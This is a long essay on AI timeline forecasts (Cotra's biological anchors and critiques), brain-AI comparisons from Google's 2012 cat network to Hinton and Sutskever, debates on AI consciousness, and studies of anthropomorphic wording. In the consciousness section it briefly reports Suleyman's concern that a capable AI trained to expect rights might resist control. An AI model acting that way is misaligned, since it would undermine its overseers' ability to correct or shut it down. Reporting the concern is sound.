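| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing that animals' nervous systems did while evolving | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

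(The other 10 percent covered the chance that none of these would be enough. The evolution anchor counted mostly nematode worms, which are so numerous that the other animals hardly affect the total.)

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how quickly better methods would reduce the amount needed. According to Alexander (2022) in *Biological Anchors*, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

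In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimate to 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. AI had improved faster than she expected. She had also come to think that AI able to do most AI research would be enough to count as transformative, because it would quickly develop the remaining capabilities. Much of that research gives feedback quickly, so she put more weight on short horizons. In early 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts from that January already looked much too conservative.

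### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected all of these forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues mostly through invented conversations with Moravec and Open Philanthropy, so the lines he gives them shouldn't be taken as their actual views.

He argues mainly that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. The brain gives them at most one data point, about what evolution needed to produce a mind by very different methods.

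He illustrated this with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparisons of computing power were just as irrelevant, because brains and machines use computation as differently as they use energy.

I don't think matching the brain's operations is quite the same as matching its power use. If the brain's work can be computed at all, a computer that can do as many operations as that work requires could do it with the right program. A computer that merely uses as many watts as the brain might not be able to, whatever its program. But this argument only covers running a finished program, and Cotra needed to know how much computing it would take to find one.

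Yudkowsky also argued that the errors would mostly be overestimates, because researchers keep discovering methods that need less computing than the best one known today. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better methods would halve the computing required every two to three and a half years. But Yudkowsky pointed out that at roughly that rate, someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing. That's hard to believe, though no one has tested it.

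He suspected that adjustable numbers like this halving time had let the model produce a familiar answer. The writer Charles Platt had joked that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median was almost exactly thirty years away. Forecasts have varied more than the joke suggests, since Turing's looked fifty years ahead and Moravec's first one about 22. The suspicion about adjustable numbers is harder to dismiss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who saw his work as building on Cotra's, changed the settings in her spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. In a discussion he started in December 2025, titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky responded that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition probably comes before the model. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions,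 though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments showed that companies could get better language models from the same amount of computing by making them smaller and training them on more text. But Cotra's brain-sized networks had a fixed size, so they now seemed to need more data and therefore more computing. With the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 pieces of text per weight, a network of 300 trillion weights needs about 6,000 trillion examples, nearly 300 times her typical figure. Her method gives the size of the brain too much influence, because it moves the forecast later when engineers find a way to build AI with less computing.

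### The case for a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, agreed with most of the specific criticisms. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. If training a brain-sized network by known methods would work and would become affordable this century, a cleverer approach could only bring the date forward. This is a good answer to the objection that AI researchers will take a different route, and Yudkowsky himself expected them to find a cheaper one. But it depends on known methods working at that size, which was far from certain in 2020. Readers also naturally took "50 percent by 2052" as an estimate of the date, rather than a limit on it.

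Alexander deliberately endorsed the report only weakly. He thought the estimate should change a reader's mind at least a little if human inventions tend to come within a few powers of ten of nature's efficiency and computing power drives AI progress. A defender in the 2025 discussion was most worried about the assumption that inventions come that close to nature's efficiency. The evidence for it was an eight-page document comparing a few natural and artificial devices. He wanted more comparisons, and a check on whether the gap had been similar in 1950 or 2000. He still thought the alternatives to the method were even worse.

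Yudkowsky also believed that Open Philanthropy had based its grants on long timelines. People who had been involved replied that many grants had targeted the possibility of AI arriving much sooner, and that a 10 percent chance of its arrival by 2036 had been reason enough to act. One of them also remembered a lot of deference to the organization's views in some communities. If that is right, the median of a forecast can shape other people's expectations even if those who commissioned it also consider the rest of its wide range.

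### The forecasts and what happened

Moravec's predictions about hardware held up well. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ operations a second in 2002, several years ahead of his forecast, although Yudkowsky dates the first supercomputers that fast to 2008. In January 2025 Nvidia released a $1,999 graphics card, the RTX 5090, that can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, as Moravec had expected of cheap machines in the 2020s. Kurzweil's 2023 target was too optimistic. A $1,600 card of that time did about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, about 1/240 of his target, though less precise arithmetic narrows the gap considerably.

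Neither machine became intelligent when it reached the forecast speed. Supercomputers reached Moravec's original figure of 10¹³ operations per second well over a decade before anyone built a chatbot that could hold a general conversation. Such chatbots depended on enormous training runs, which his calculation didn't include.

Cotra did include training, and she forecast spending on it better than many professional forecasters did. In her report, she expected a billion-dollar training run in 2025. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. Companies' actual spending was much closer to her forecast.

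Cotra's largest error was underestimating how quickly methods would improve. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander draws on John Crox's comparison of her forecasts with figures from the research organization Epoch AI. Her assumptions implied that "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7, because companies used 3.6 times as much computing each year and methods became three times as efficient, while Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year. Over five years, the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of more than 200.

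She based the efficiency gain on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because researchers had been working directly on that one benchmark, and she thought progress towards a general system would be slower. Even without this change, the gain would have been only about 1.7 times a year. She had also said that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

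When Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, it gave a date of about 2030. Yudkowsky had therefore been right that the earlier version's date was too late. As Alexander reads him, he had expected AI to come early either because existing methods produced results quickly or because researchers found new ones. So far the first has happened, as companies have mostly kept training larger networks with better versions of the same methods.

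AI models still use far less computing than most of the anchors require. In late 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. If methods had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, 10²⁶ operations would equal about 7 × 10²⁸ in Cotra's terms. That is more than her typical lifetime requirement but less than a hundredth of her requirement for short horizons.

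Models trained with this much computing can already do a great deal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that rates a task by how long it takes a person. METR had earlier found that the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tests include much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Much of the progress has been in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The models did worse when they had to use judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

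Alexander thinks METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest horizons, since models can already do tasks that take seconds without being transformative. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model acts during training before it gets feedback. A model could learn from short examples and still succeed at long tasks, which would count in favour of her anchors that require less compute.

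The forecast hasn't failed yet by Cotra's own definition, because the world economy isn't growing ten times as fast. One participant in the 2025 discussion still expected that to happen around 2045. But Alexander no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, and the pace of progress since he wrote that in early 2026 makes it look even less plausible.

### When a wrong brain gives the right date

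If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Crox's recalculation will look impressive, but he already knew the growth rates of 2020 to 2025 when he made it. The corrected model's predicted date also depends surprisingly little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. With effective compute growing 10.7 times a year, a requirement ten times higher delays the predicted date by only about a year, and going from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top delays it by about four.

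Someone who knew nothing about synapses could have guessed in 2020 that human-level AI would need a hundred billion times as much computing as GPT-3. With growth of 10.7 times a year, that gives 2031. An error of a factor of a thousand in either direction would move the date by about three years. Since so many requirements lead to nearly the same date, a correct date would be very weak evidence that the brain was a good guide to the requirement. Alexander found something similar when he considered dropping all the anchors except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The forecast hardly changed, and he couldn't tell whether the averaging had worked as intended or Cotra had been lucky.

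Kurzweil may yet be right about 2029, even though his forecast for a $1,000 computer was wrong. The assumption that more computing brings more capable AI has the best record of any part of these forecasts. Moravec found support for it in robots, and the growth of language models has since provided much more. A forecaster who ignored the brain would find this assumption just as useful.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now work largely from measurements of AI itself. In November 2026 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their evidence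 is limited because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Still, it shows something about how much AI already contributes to research, which estimates of the brain's computing power could not.

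## How researchers, companies and the press have used the comparison since 2012

In June 2012 Google announced that a neural network had learned to recognize cats using unlabeled images from YouTube videos. Since then, people have compared AI with the brain to explain new products, to raise money for research, to predict that machines will overtake people and, most recently, to argue about whether machines can suffer.

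### Google's cats

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network on ten million unlabeled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network had a billion weights, compared with about ten million in other large networks at the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network learned to reconstruct its input from the activity of its own units, with a penalty for having too many of them active at once.

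Some neuroscientists suspected that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one kind of object or even one person. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could develop such a unit from unlabelled pictures. If it could, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing a lot of them. Their network's layers alternated between detecting features and tolerating shifts in position, as in the neocognitron. They also let each position have its own weights, partly because they thought this was more biologically plausible than sharing weights across positions.

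After training, they tested the units on labelled pictures and reported the best one for each category:

| Pictures to detect | Always answering "no" | Best unit before training | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

The cat unit classified about 75 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 65 percent for always answering "not a cat". Jeff Dean of Google told the *New York Times* that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat", but the network had no way of marking that unit as its cat detector. The experimenters found the unit by using pictures that people had already sorted into cats and other things. The result for faces is more convincing, because when the experimenters repeated the training without any frames in which a standard program found a face,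 the best unit's score fell to 72.5 percent.

Google also reported a 70 percent improvement on a test with 22,000 categories of object, from 9.3 percent correct to 15.8. For this test, Le and colleagues trained the network further on labelled pictures. When they skipped the unlabelled training, the network reached 13.6 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on the network teaching itself.

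Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), invited readers to imagine a small "newborn brain" watching YouTube for a week, but also warned that there was no accepted way to compare artificial networks with brains. The *New York Times* story, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), opened with Google's "simulation of the human brain". Much further down, Andrew Ng called matching the network's weights with synapses "a loose and frankly awful analogy". Popular Science (2012) wrote that Google had "created a simulated human brain" that browsed the internet and learned facts about the world. As in 1946, some of the coverage went well beyond what the engineers believed, but this time the engineers had used "brain simulations" in their own title.

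The comparisons of size were also unreliable. Le and colleagues wrote that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their network, which would give it about 10¹⁵ connections. Dean and Ng gave the whole adult brain about 10¹⁴, a tenth as many, so at least one of these figures was wrong. One expert nevertheless told Markoff that computers might model the full visual cortex by the end of the decade. Ng was more cautious and suspected that nobody had found the right algorithm yet.

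### Promises to build a brain

Google's engineers used "simulation" loosely, but Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, meant it literally. In 2009 he told a TED audience in Oxford that scientists could build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as a flagship, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade. Its best-known goal was to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer, so that researchers could use the simulation to study diseases and design new kinds of computer.

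Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project in 2014, complaining about its management and narrow aims. Many also thought a full simulation was premature, because nobody had measured most of the connections it would need. The project changed its leadership in 2015 and put less emphasis on the simulation. That year Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many.

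The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform, but no simulated human brain. Its ten years amounted to a rough test of the hypothesis that copying the brain's mechanism is the best way to reproduce its abilities. In the same period, engineers who mostly ignored that mechanism went from AlexNet to GPT-4. The test wasn't fair, since companies spent far more on their networks and Markram wanted to understand the brain as well as imitate it. But it does show that engineers could build a machine that could hold a conversation without first completing a simulation of the brain.

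In 2013, while working for a DARPA programme, IBM said that it eventually wanted to build a system with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt and fit into two litres. Its TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons. IBM later combined 64 of these chips for the US Air Force, for a total of 64 million neurons, less than a hundredth of its goal.

These totals depend on what counts as a neuron. In 2009, IBM announced that it had simulated a network on the scale of a cat's cortex. Markram wrote to the company's chief technology officer calling this a hoax, because each simulated neuron was a point without branches. IBM's units were similar to those in ordinary neural networks, so a machine with as many units as a cat has neurons wouldn't necessarily do anything a cat does.

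### LeCun's bats

Yann LeCun, who by then ran AI research at Facebook, wanted people to compare neural networks to the brain less often. In 2015 Lee Gomes of *IEEE Spectrum* asked him for his least favourite definition of deep learning. He chose "It works just like the brain", according to the extracts in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*. He said the description gave the technology "a bit of the aura of magic" and led people to claim things that weren't true. He thought such claims had caused the field's earlier collapses in funding. The perceptron's history only partly supports this view, since researchers also left because they couldn't train several layers. LeCun preferred to call the parts of his networks "units" instead of "neurons".

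In *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016), the slides for his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun concluded that engineers should draw inspiration from the brain without copying it. The slides present the brain as proof that intelligent machines are possible, just as birds and bats were proof that flight was possible. They then show a flying machine by the French engineer Clément Ader, who copied the bat. An earlier machine of his left the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew, but Ader never managed sustained, controlled flight.

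The existence proof depends only on the premise that a brain is a physical thing, not on any resemblance between units and neurons. But the advice to "draw inspiration" from the brain is hard to follow, because AI researchers have no theory of which of its features produce intelligence. Aircraft designers, by contrast, have a theory of lift, so they can say why a plane needs a curved wing but doesn't need to flap it.

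### Hinton changes his mind

In a panel transcript published by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT (CBMM, 2023), Geoffrey Hinton said he had believed for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed it. He had changed his mind that spring while thinking about how to save energy with analog hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages.

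In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton argued that a low-power analog computer could learn to exploit the quirks of its own parts, much as a brain does. What it learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed, so he called this "mortal" computation. A digital network uses more power, but engineers can copy it exactly and run the copies on different machines. Each copy can learn from different data, and all of them can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

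Suppose three copies of a neural network start with the same weight, 0.5. After reading different texts, they would change it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so all three move to 0.52, and each has learned something from texts it never read. This works because the weight has the same role in every copy. Two people can't do this because their synapses can't be matched up, so one has to teach the other slowly, in words. The argument depends on this difference between neural networks and brains, and doesn't require artificial neurons to resemble real ones.

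Hinton's other argument does depend on a resemblance between neural networks and the brain. He told the American television journalist Scott Pelley, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces, that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". He inferred that the chatbot probably has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

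This treats a weight and a synapse as comparable stores of knowledge, which is the analogy that Ng had called awful. Hinton's inference could survive some error here, since the brain would still have 25 times the chatbot's capacity if a synapse held only a quarter as much as a weight. A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as knowledge. A chatbot has read far more than any person could, but much of a brain's wiring is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and nobody knows how to compare those skills with knowledge of medieval history. The comparison is therefore good evidence that networks can store a great deal of text in few connections, but weaker evidence that they learn better in general.

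People often object that a child needs far fewer examples than a network. Hinton answered on the panel that people who say this are comparing an educated student with a network that starts from nothing. He said the gap is much smaller when both are given a new task after the network has already learned from a huge amount of text. That is a fair comparison of how they perform now, though the network still needed all that text to reach that level.

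Demis Hassabis, on the same panel, said the most advanced systems were increasingly diverging from how the brain might work. He credited neuroscience with a "soup of ideas" but thought its influence had perhaps peaked. He now wanted to use neuroscientists' methods to analyse what goes on inside AI systems. A year later Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who led the 2023 call for more NeuroAI research, told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers were "almost a counter-example" to its successes. Zador's remark is more convincing because it counts against his own programme.

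Hinton also said on the panel that dropout came from thinking about neurons that sometimes fail to fire. The 2012 paper on dropout compared it to sexual reproduction, and in an online discussion in 2014 he credited his bank, which kept moving its tellers around. He supposed the bank did this to stop them conspiring to commit fraud, which gave him the idea of stopping units from conspiring. All three accounts may be true, but together they make it hard to say how much of the invention came from the brain.

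### A physics prize for networks

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and John Hopfield. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) said the technology was "originally inspired by the structure of the brain". *They used physics to find patterns in information* (Nobel Prize, 2024), the longer explanation for the public, used the heading "Mimics the brain" but also stated that computers cannot think. *The discovery of tools key to machine learning wins the 2024 physics Nobel* (Science News, 2024) described tools that "seek to mimic the functioning of the human brain". The comparison had shifted from where the idea came from to what today's systems are meant to do.

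The public explanation also said that Donald Hebb's idea of strengthening connections between neurons that work together is still one of the basic rules for training networks. This is half true of the invention for which Hinton won the prize, the Boltzmann machine. It is a Hopfield network with hidden units and an element of chance. Instead of always moving downhill in energy, it visits every pattern with a probability proportional to e⁻ᴱ, where E is the pattern's energy. A pattern with an energy of 1 therefore comes up about 7.4 times as often as one with an energy of 3. Training compares how often two units are on together in two conditions:

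Δw = η(p_data − p_free)

p_data is the proportion of time that both units are on when the network is given examples, and p_free is the proportion when it runs by itself. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the weight between the units rises. The p_data term is Hebb's rule, and the p_free term reverses it, so that learning stops when the network's own patterns match the examples. The Nobel explanation omits that large modern networks mostly learn by backpropagation, which isn't Hebb's rule.

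Hinton himself claimed less for the resemblance. Science News Explores' *Two AI trailblazers win the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) quotes him as saying that in trying to understand the brain he had "helped to create a technology that works surprisingly well".

### The blue brain

The Academy's text came with a drawing of a natural neuron beside an artificial one. News sites more often use a stock picture of a whole brain, usually glowing blue. In *AI as a flying blue brain?* (2022), an essay for the Berlin research institute HIIG, Johanna Wallenborn asks why an image search for AI, a branch of computer science, brings up the human nervous system. She argues that the brain suggests something related to us, while the blue, green and purple make it seem cold and distant. She also points out that people once compared new machines such as telegraphs to the mind, which seemed more familiar,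 whereas neuroscientists now use computers to explain the brain and people talk about feeling "wired".

Wallenborn's essay interprets the pictures but doesn't measure their effect on readers. The closest experiments tested a different kind of picture, brain scans printed beside psychology articles. A 2008 study found that the scans made the articles' reasoning seem more convincing, but ten later experiments found little or no effect. A picture of a glowing brain might still suggest that a machine thinks, even if a brain scan doesn't make an argument more persuasive.

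The words companies use for their models can also suggest a comparison with the brain. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* objects to companies that sell "thinking" and "reasoning" models. It asks whether people would take a model's advice on sensitive matters if the company called it "think-token-augmented next-word prediction". The drawback of this deliberately ugly alternative is that it describes how the model produces text but not how hard a problem the text can solve.

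### Sutskever's ten layers

Ilya Sutskever, who had studied under Hinton, continued to use comparisons with the brain to argue for what neural networks could do. At a conference in Vancouver in December 2024, he revisited a claim he had made ten years earlier, that a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. He reasoned that real neurons are slow, so a signal can pass through only about ten of them in that time. If artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones, ten layers should be able to do the same work.

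Sutskever's argument depends on the resemblance between neurons and units. If each neuron takes five to eight layers to reproduce, as David Beniaguev found for one simulated cell, ten neurons in a row would take 50 to 80 layers. Engineers can build networks that deep, so this changes Sutskever's layer count more than his conclusion. A more important limitation is that the argument shows only that suitable weights exist. Someone still has to find them, and Widrow's group had tried and failed to do so in the 1960s. Sutskever's best evidence that training would work was its earlier success in networks like AlexNet and the translation system he was looking back on.

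In his "digital brain" speech in Toronto in June 2025, Ilya Sutskever concluded that AI could do "anything which I can learn", as The Decoder reported. He guessed that this might take three, five or maybe ten years. His argument no longer relied on artificial units being similar to neurons, and it doesn't support any particular date.

That November Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when he draws on the brain in his research, he asks which of its features are fundamental. He thinks neurons probably matter because there are so many of them, while the folds of the cortex probably don't. Such a belief helps him keep going when an experiment fails, because the idea may be right and the program may just have a bug. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it could also keep a researcher attached to a wrong idea for years. He had told the 2023 panel that borrowing from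 neuroscience takes "incredible taste".

### Does a machine need a brain to feel?

Hinton has gone further than Sutskever, extending the comparison from abilities to conscious experience. In a radio interview in January 2025, he said he thought AI might already be conscious, and offered a thought experiment that philosophers have discussed for decades. If one of your neurons were replaced with a tiny device that responded to every signal exactly as the neuron did, he argued, you would surely still be conscious, so replacing the rest one by one shouldn't make a difference either.

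The philosopher David Chalmers has defended a careful version of this argument. It gives good reason to doubt that being made of silicon rules out consciousness. But the devices have to do everything that matters in a real neuron, and the units in a chatbot do far less. The argument therefore supports the idea of a conscious copy of a brain much better than the idea of a conscious language model.

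The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of, because its cells are constantly keeping themselves alive, and that consciousness may depend on this. The brain he describes resembles Hinton's mortal computer, whose program can't run on any other hardware. Hinton suggested that digital minds may be better than ours because their software can be separated from their hardware, but Seth sees that separation as a reason to doubt that they feel anything.

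In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 others compared AI systems with brains at a higher level than neurons. They assumed that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, then drew up a list of properties from neuroscientific theories to check the systems against. According to one theory, a brain is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many specialized processes at once. A machine could be organized this way without anything like a neuron. They concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Someone who shares Seth's doubts would reject their assumption and so wouldn't accept the list as a test.

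In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. The company took no position on whether the models are conscious. It gave some parallels with the brain as reasons to take the possibility seriously, such as the edge detectors that develop in both artificial and biological networks, and listed differences in material, body and development as reasons for doubt. The edge detectors are weak evidence, since LeCun's digit reader had similar ones in 1989 and few people thought it might have feelings.

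Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects this uncertainty. In 2025 he said that only biological beings can be conscious, and that people have rights because they can suffer, whereas AI models can't. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he calls AIs "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". Language models do complete sequences, but that doesn't establish that they are hollow, because a description of a system's output leaves open what happens inside it. Suleyman's claim that only biological beings can be conscious needs support from something like Seth's theory, which is a serious position but not an established fact.

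Suleyman's practical argument against Anthropic doesn't depend on the brain. He fears that a very capable system will be impossible to control if its makers have trained it to expect that it may be conscious and deserve rights. This could happen even if the system felt nothing, since it would only have to act on the belief, and proof that it was conscious would not make it any easier to control. Anthropic is cautious because its models may have interests that count morally, an issue it calls "live enough to warrant caution". Proof that Claude is not conscious would remove Anthropic's reason for protecting it. Suleyman was still making his case in December 2026, when TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported his latest remarks from a podcast.

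## What the comparison does to public beliefs and court rulings

Suleyman worries about what a machine may come to believe about itself, but critics of brain-like and human-like wording more often worry about how it affects people. They say readers who hear that a machine thinks, knows things or has a brain will overrate its abilities, trust it too much and blame it for harms its makers caused. Robert Lee's 1963 survey couldn't settle whether they are right. Since 2023, researchers have asked thousands of people what they compare AI to, searched the news for human-like wording, and randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of the same machine.

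### What people compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The samples matched the US population and gave 11,790 valid metaphors. The researchers sorted most of these into 20 groups, partly with software and partly by hand.

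About 10 percent of the metaphors (1,187) compared AI to a brain. Only tools, such as calculators and Swiss Army knives, were more common (1,233), and search engines came third. The share of brain metaphors showed no clear trend over the period.

The metaphors as a whole did become more human-like. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to calculate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent, as people compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants and less often to computers and search engines. A brain is an "it", so comparing AI to a brain may not count as human-like on this measure.

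People who used more human-like metaphors for AI tended to trust it more, although trust was more strongly linked to how warm or competent the metaphor made AI seem. People who compared AI to a brain also trusted it more, even after Cheng and colleagues controlled for human-likeness, warmth and competence. But these links are weak. Demographic differences, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding all 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3 percent, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence explained 6 percent more. Women trusted AI less than men did, even though they used more human-like metaphors.

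The survey can't show that the metaphors cause the trust. Good results from a chatbot may lead someone both to trust it and to think of it as a brain.

Journalists, who might be blamed for the growth in human-like metaphors, seem to use them less than critics suppose. Jeanine Aune and three colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of online news from 20 countries for mental verbs, such as "knows" and "learns", used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". According to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026), such pairings were uncommon. The most frequent verb was "needs" for "AI", with 661 instances, and "knows" for "ChatGPT", with 32.

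Many of these phrases didn't make AI sound human. "AI needs large amounts of data" is no different from "the car needs gas", while "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing a person. Aune's group thought that Associated Press guidance discouraging journalists from attributing human emotions to AI may have had some influence.

The raw counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often the articles mentioned AI. A search for mental verbs also misses phrases like "digital brain" and the pictures of glowing brains above the articles. Still, if news writers rarely say that ChatGPT knows things, readers may be getting that idea from using ChatGPT, which answers in fluent sentences and calls itself "I".

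### The same facts in different words

Critics of human-like language have mostly assumed that it changes what people believe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 815 Americans with no background in computer science.

Each participant read seven or eight pages of real articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Hou and colleagues had edited every article into two versions with the same content. The human-like version described the machine doing things that people do. The plain version described people using the machine, or used more mechanical verbs. For example, one human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version had "the mechanisms behind them".

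A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, which let the experimenters check whether a single reading could change anyone's mind. The results included only participants who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects:

- who is to blame when AI causes harm (the user, the developer or the AI itself)
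- whether people might lose control of AI
- whether it will match or replace doctors, teachers and other people
- how much safety testing can achieve
- whether AI is good or bad for society

The table shows the average change on two of these, in points on a five-point scale. A positive number means a more favourable view of AI or more confidence in testing.

| Text | Effect of AI on society | What safety testing can achieve |
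|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Dangers of AI | −0.40 | −0.32 |

The wording made almost no difference, while the articles about danger clearly changed people's views on both subjects. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A factor of 8 in favour of "no effect" means the results were eight times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of roughly the size they were looking for. They divided the five subjects into 13 measures. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. It was inconclusive for the other measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

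This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. For language models alone, seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect by a factor of at least 3. When Hou and colleagues repeated the calculation for effects half as large, only two did.

The articles about danger may also have had more influence than the analysis suggests. They warned about AI escaping human control, yet agreement that this could happen fell slightly after people read them, by 0.14 points, probably because the questions had changed. People judged mild statements before reading, such as that AI can influence opinions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may be unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell further in the other four groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points, so the danger articles may well have increased people's fears, but the experimenters compared this group only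 with its own earlier answers. The question about society is more reliable because it was the same both times.

Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words. The version they had read did not clearly affect how many human-like expressions they used. Hou and colleagues report that people used more of these expressions after reading the danger articles, but the Bayes factor for this result, 2.67, is below their own threshold of 3.

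The experiment did not measure whether participants believed that AI can think, understand or feel, the beliefs that human-like wording seems most likely to affect. It also did not vary the brain vocabulary in the text about language models, since both versions explained that these are "neural networks" built by "deep learning".

### "Judy's brain" and "Judy's CPU"

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, varied the brain vocabulary in product descriptions. They invented 16 products and showed them to 954 people in eight pairs. They described one product in each pair in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. For each pair, people said which product they would trust more, which would give better results, or both.

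One of the products was Judy, a system that informs juries about the law. In one description, Judy "uses neural networks", and its "brain" has "digital neurons" that digest old trials. In the other, it uses "weighted networks", and algorithms process the trials in its "CPU".

When people chose a product for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a difference that could easily be chance. For products with a brain-like description, they picked that version 601 times out of 1,243, or 48 percent. If brain words make people trust a product more, the effect was too small to detect here.

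Inie and colleagues report that people preferred the plain version of Judy but the brain version of its rival, JurisDecide. This odd result looks like an accident of group sizes. In the first of their two studies, 177 people saw that combination and only 138 saw the reverse, so those two versions had more chances to be chosen. Judy received 50 percent of the choices in the larger group and 43 percent in the smaller one, which saw its brain version. That gap could also be chance.

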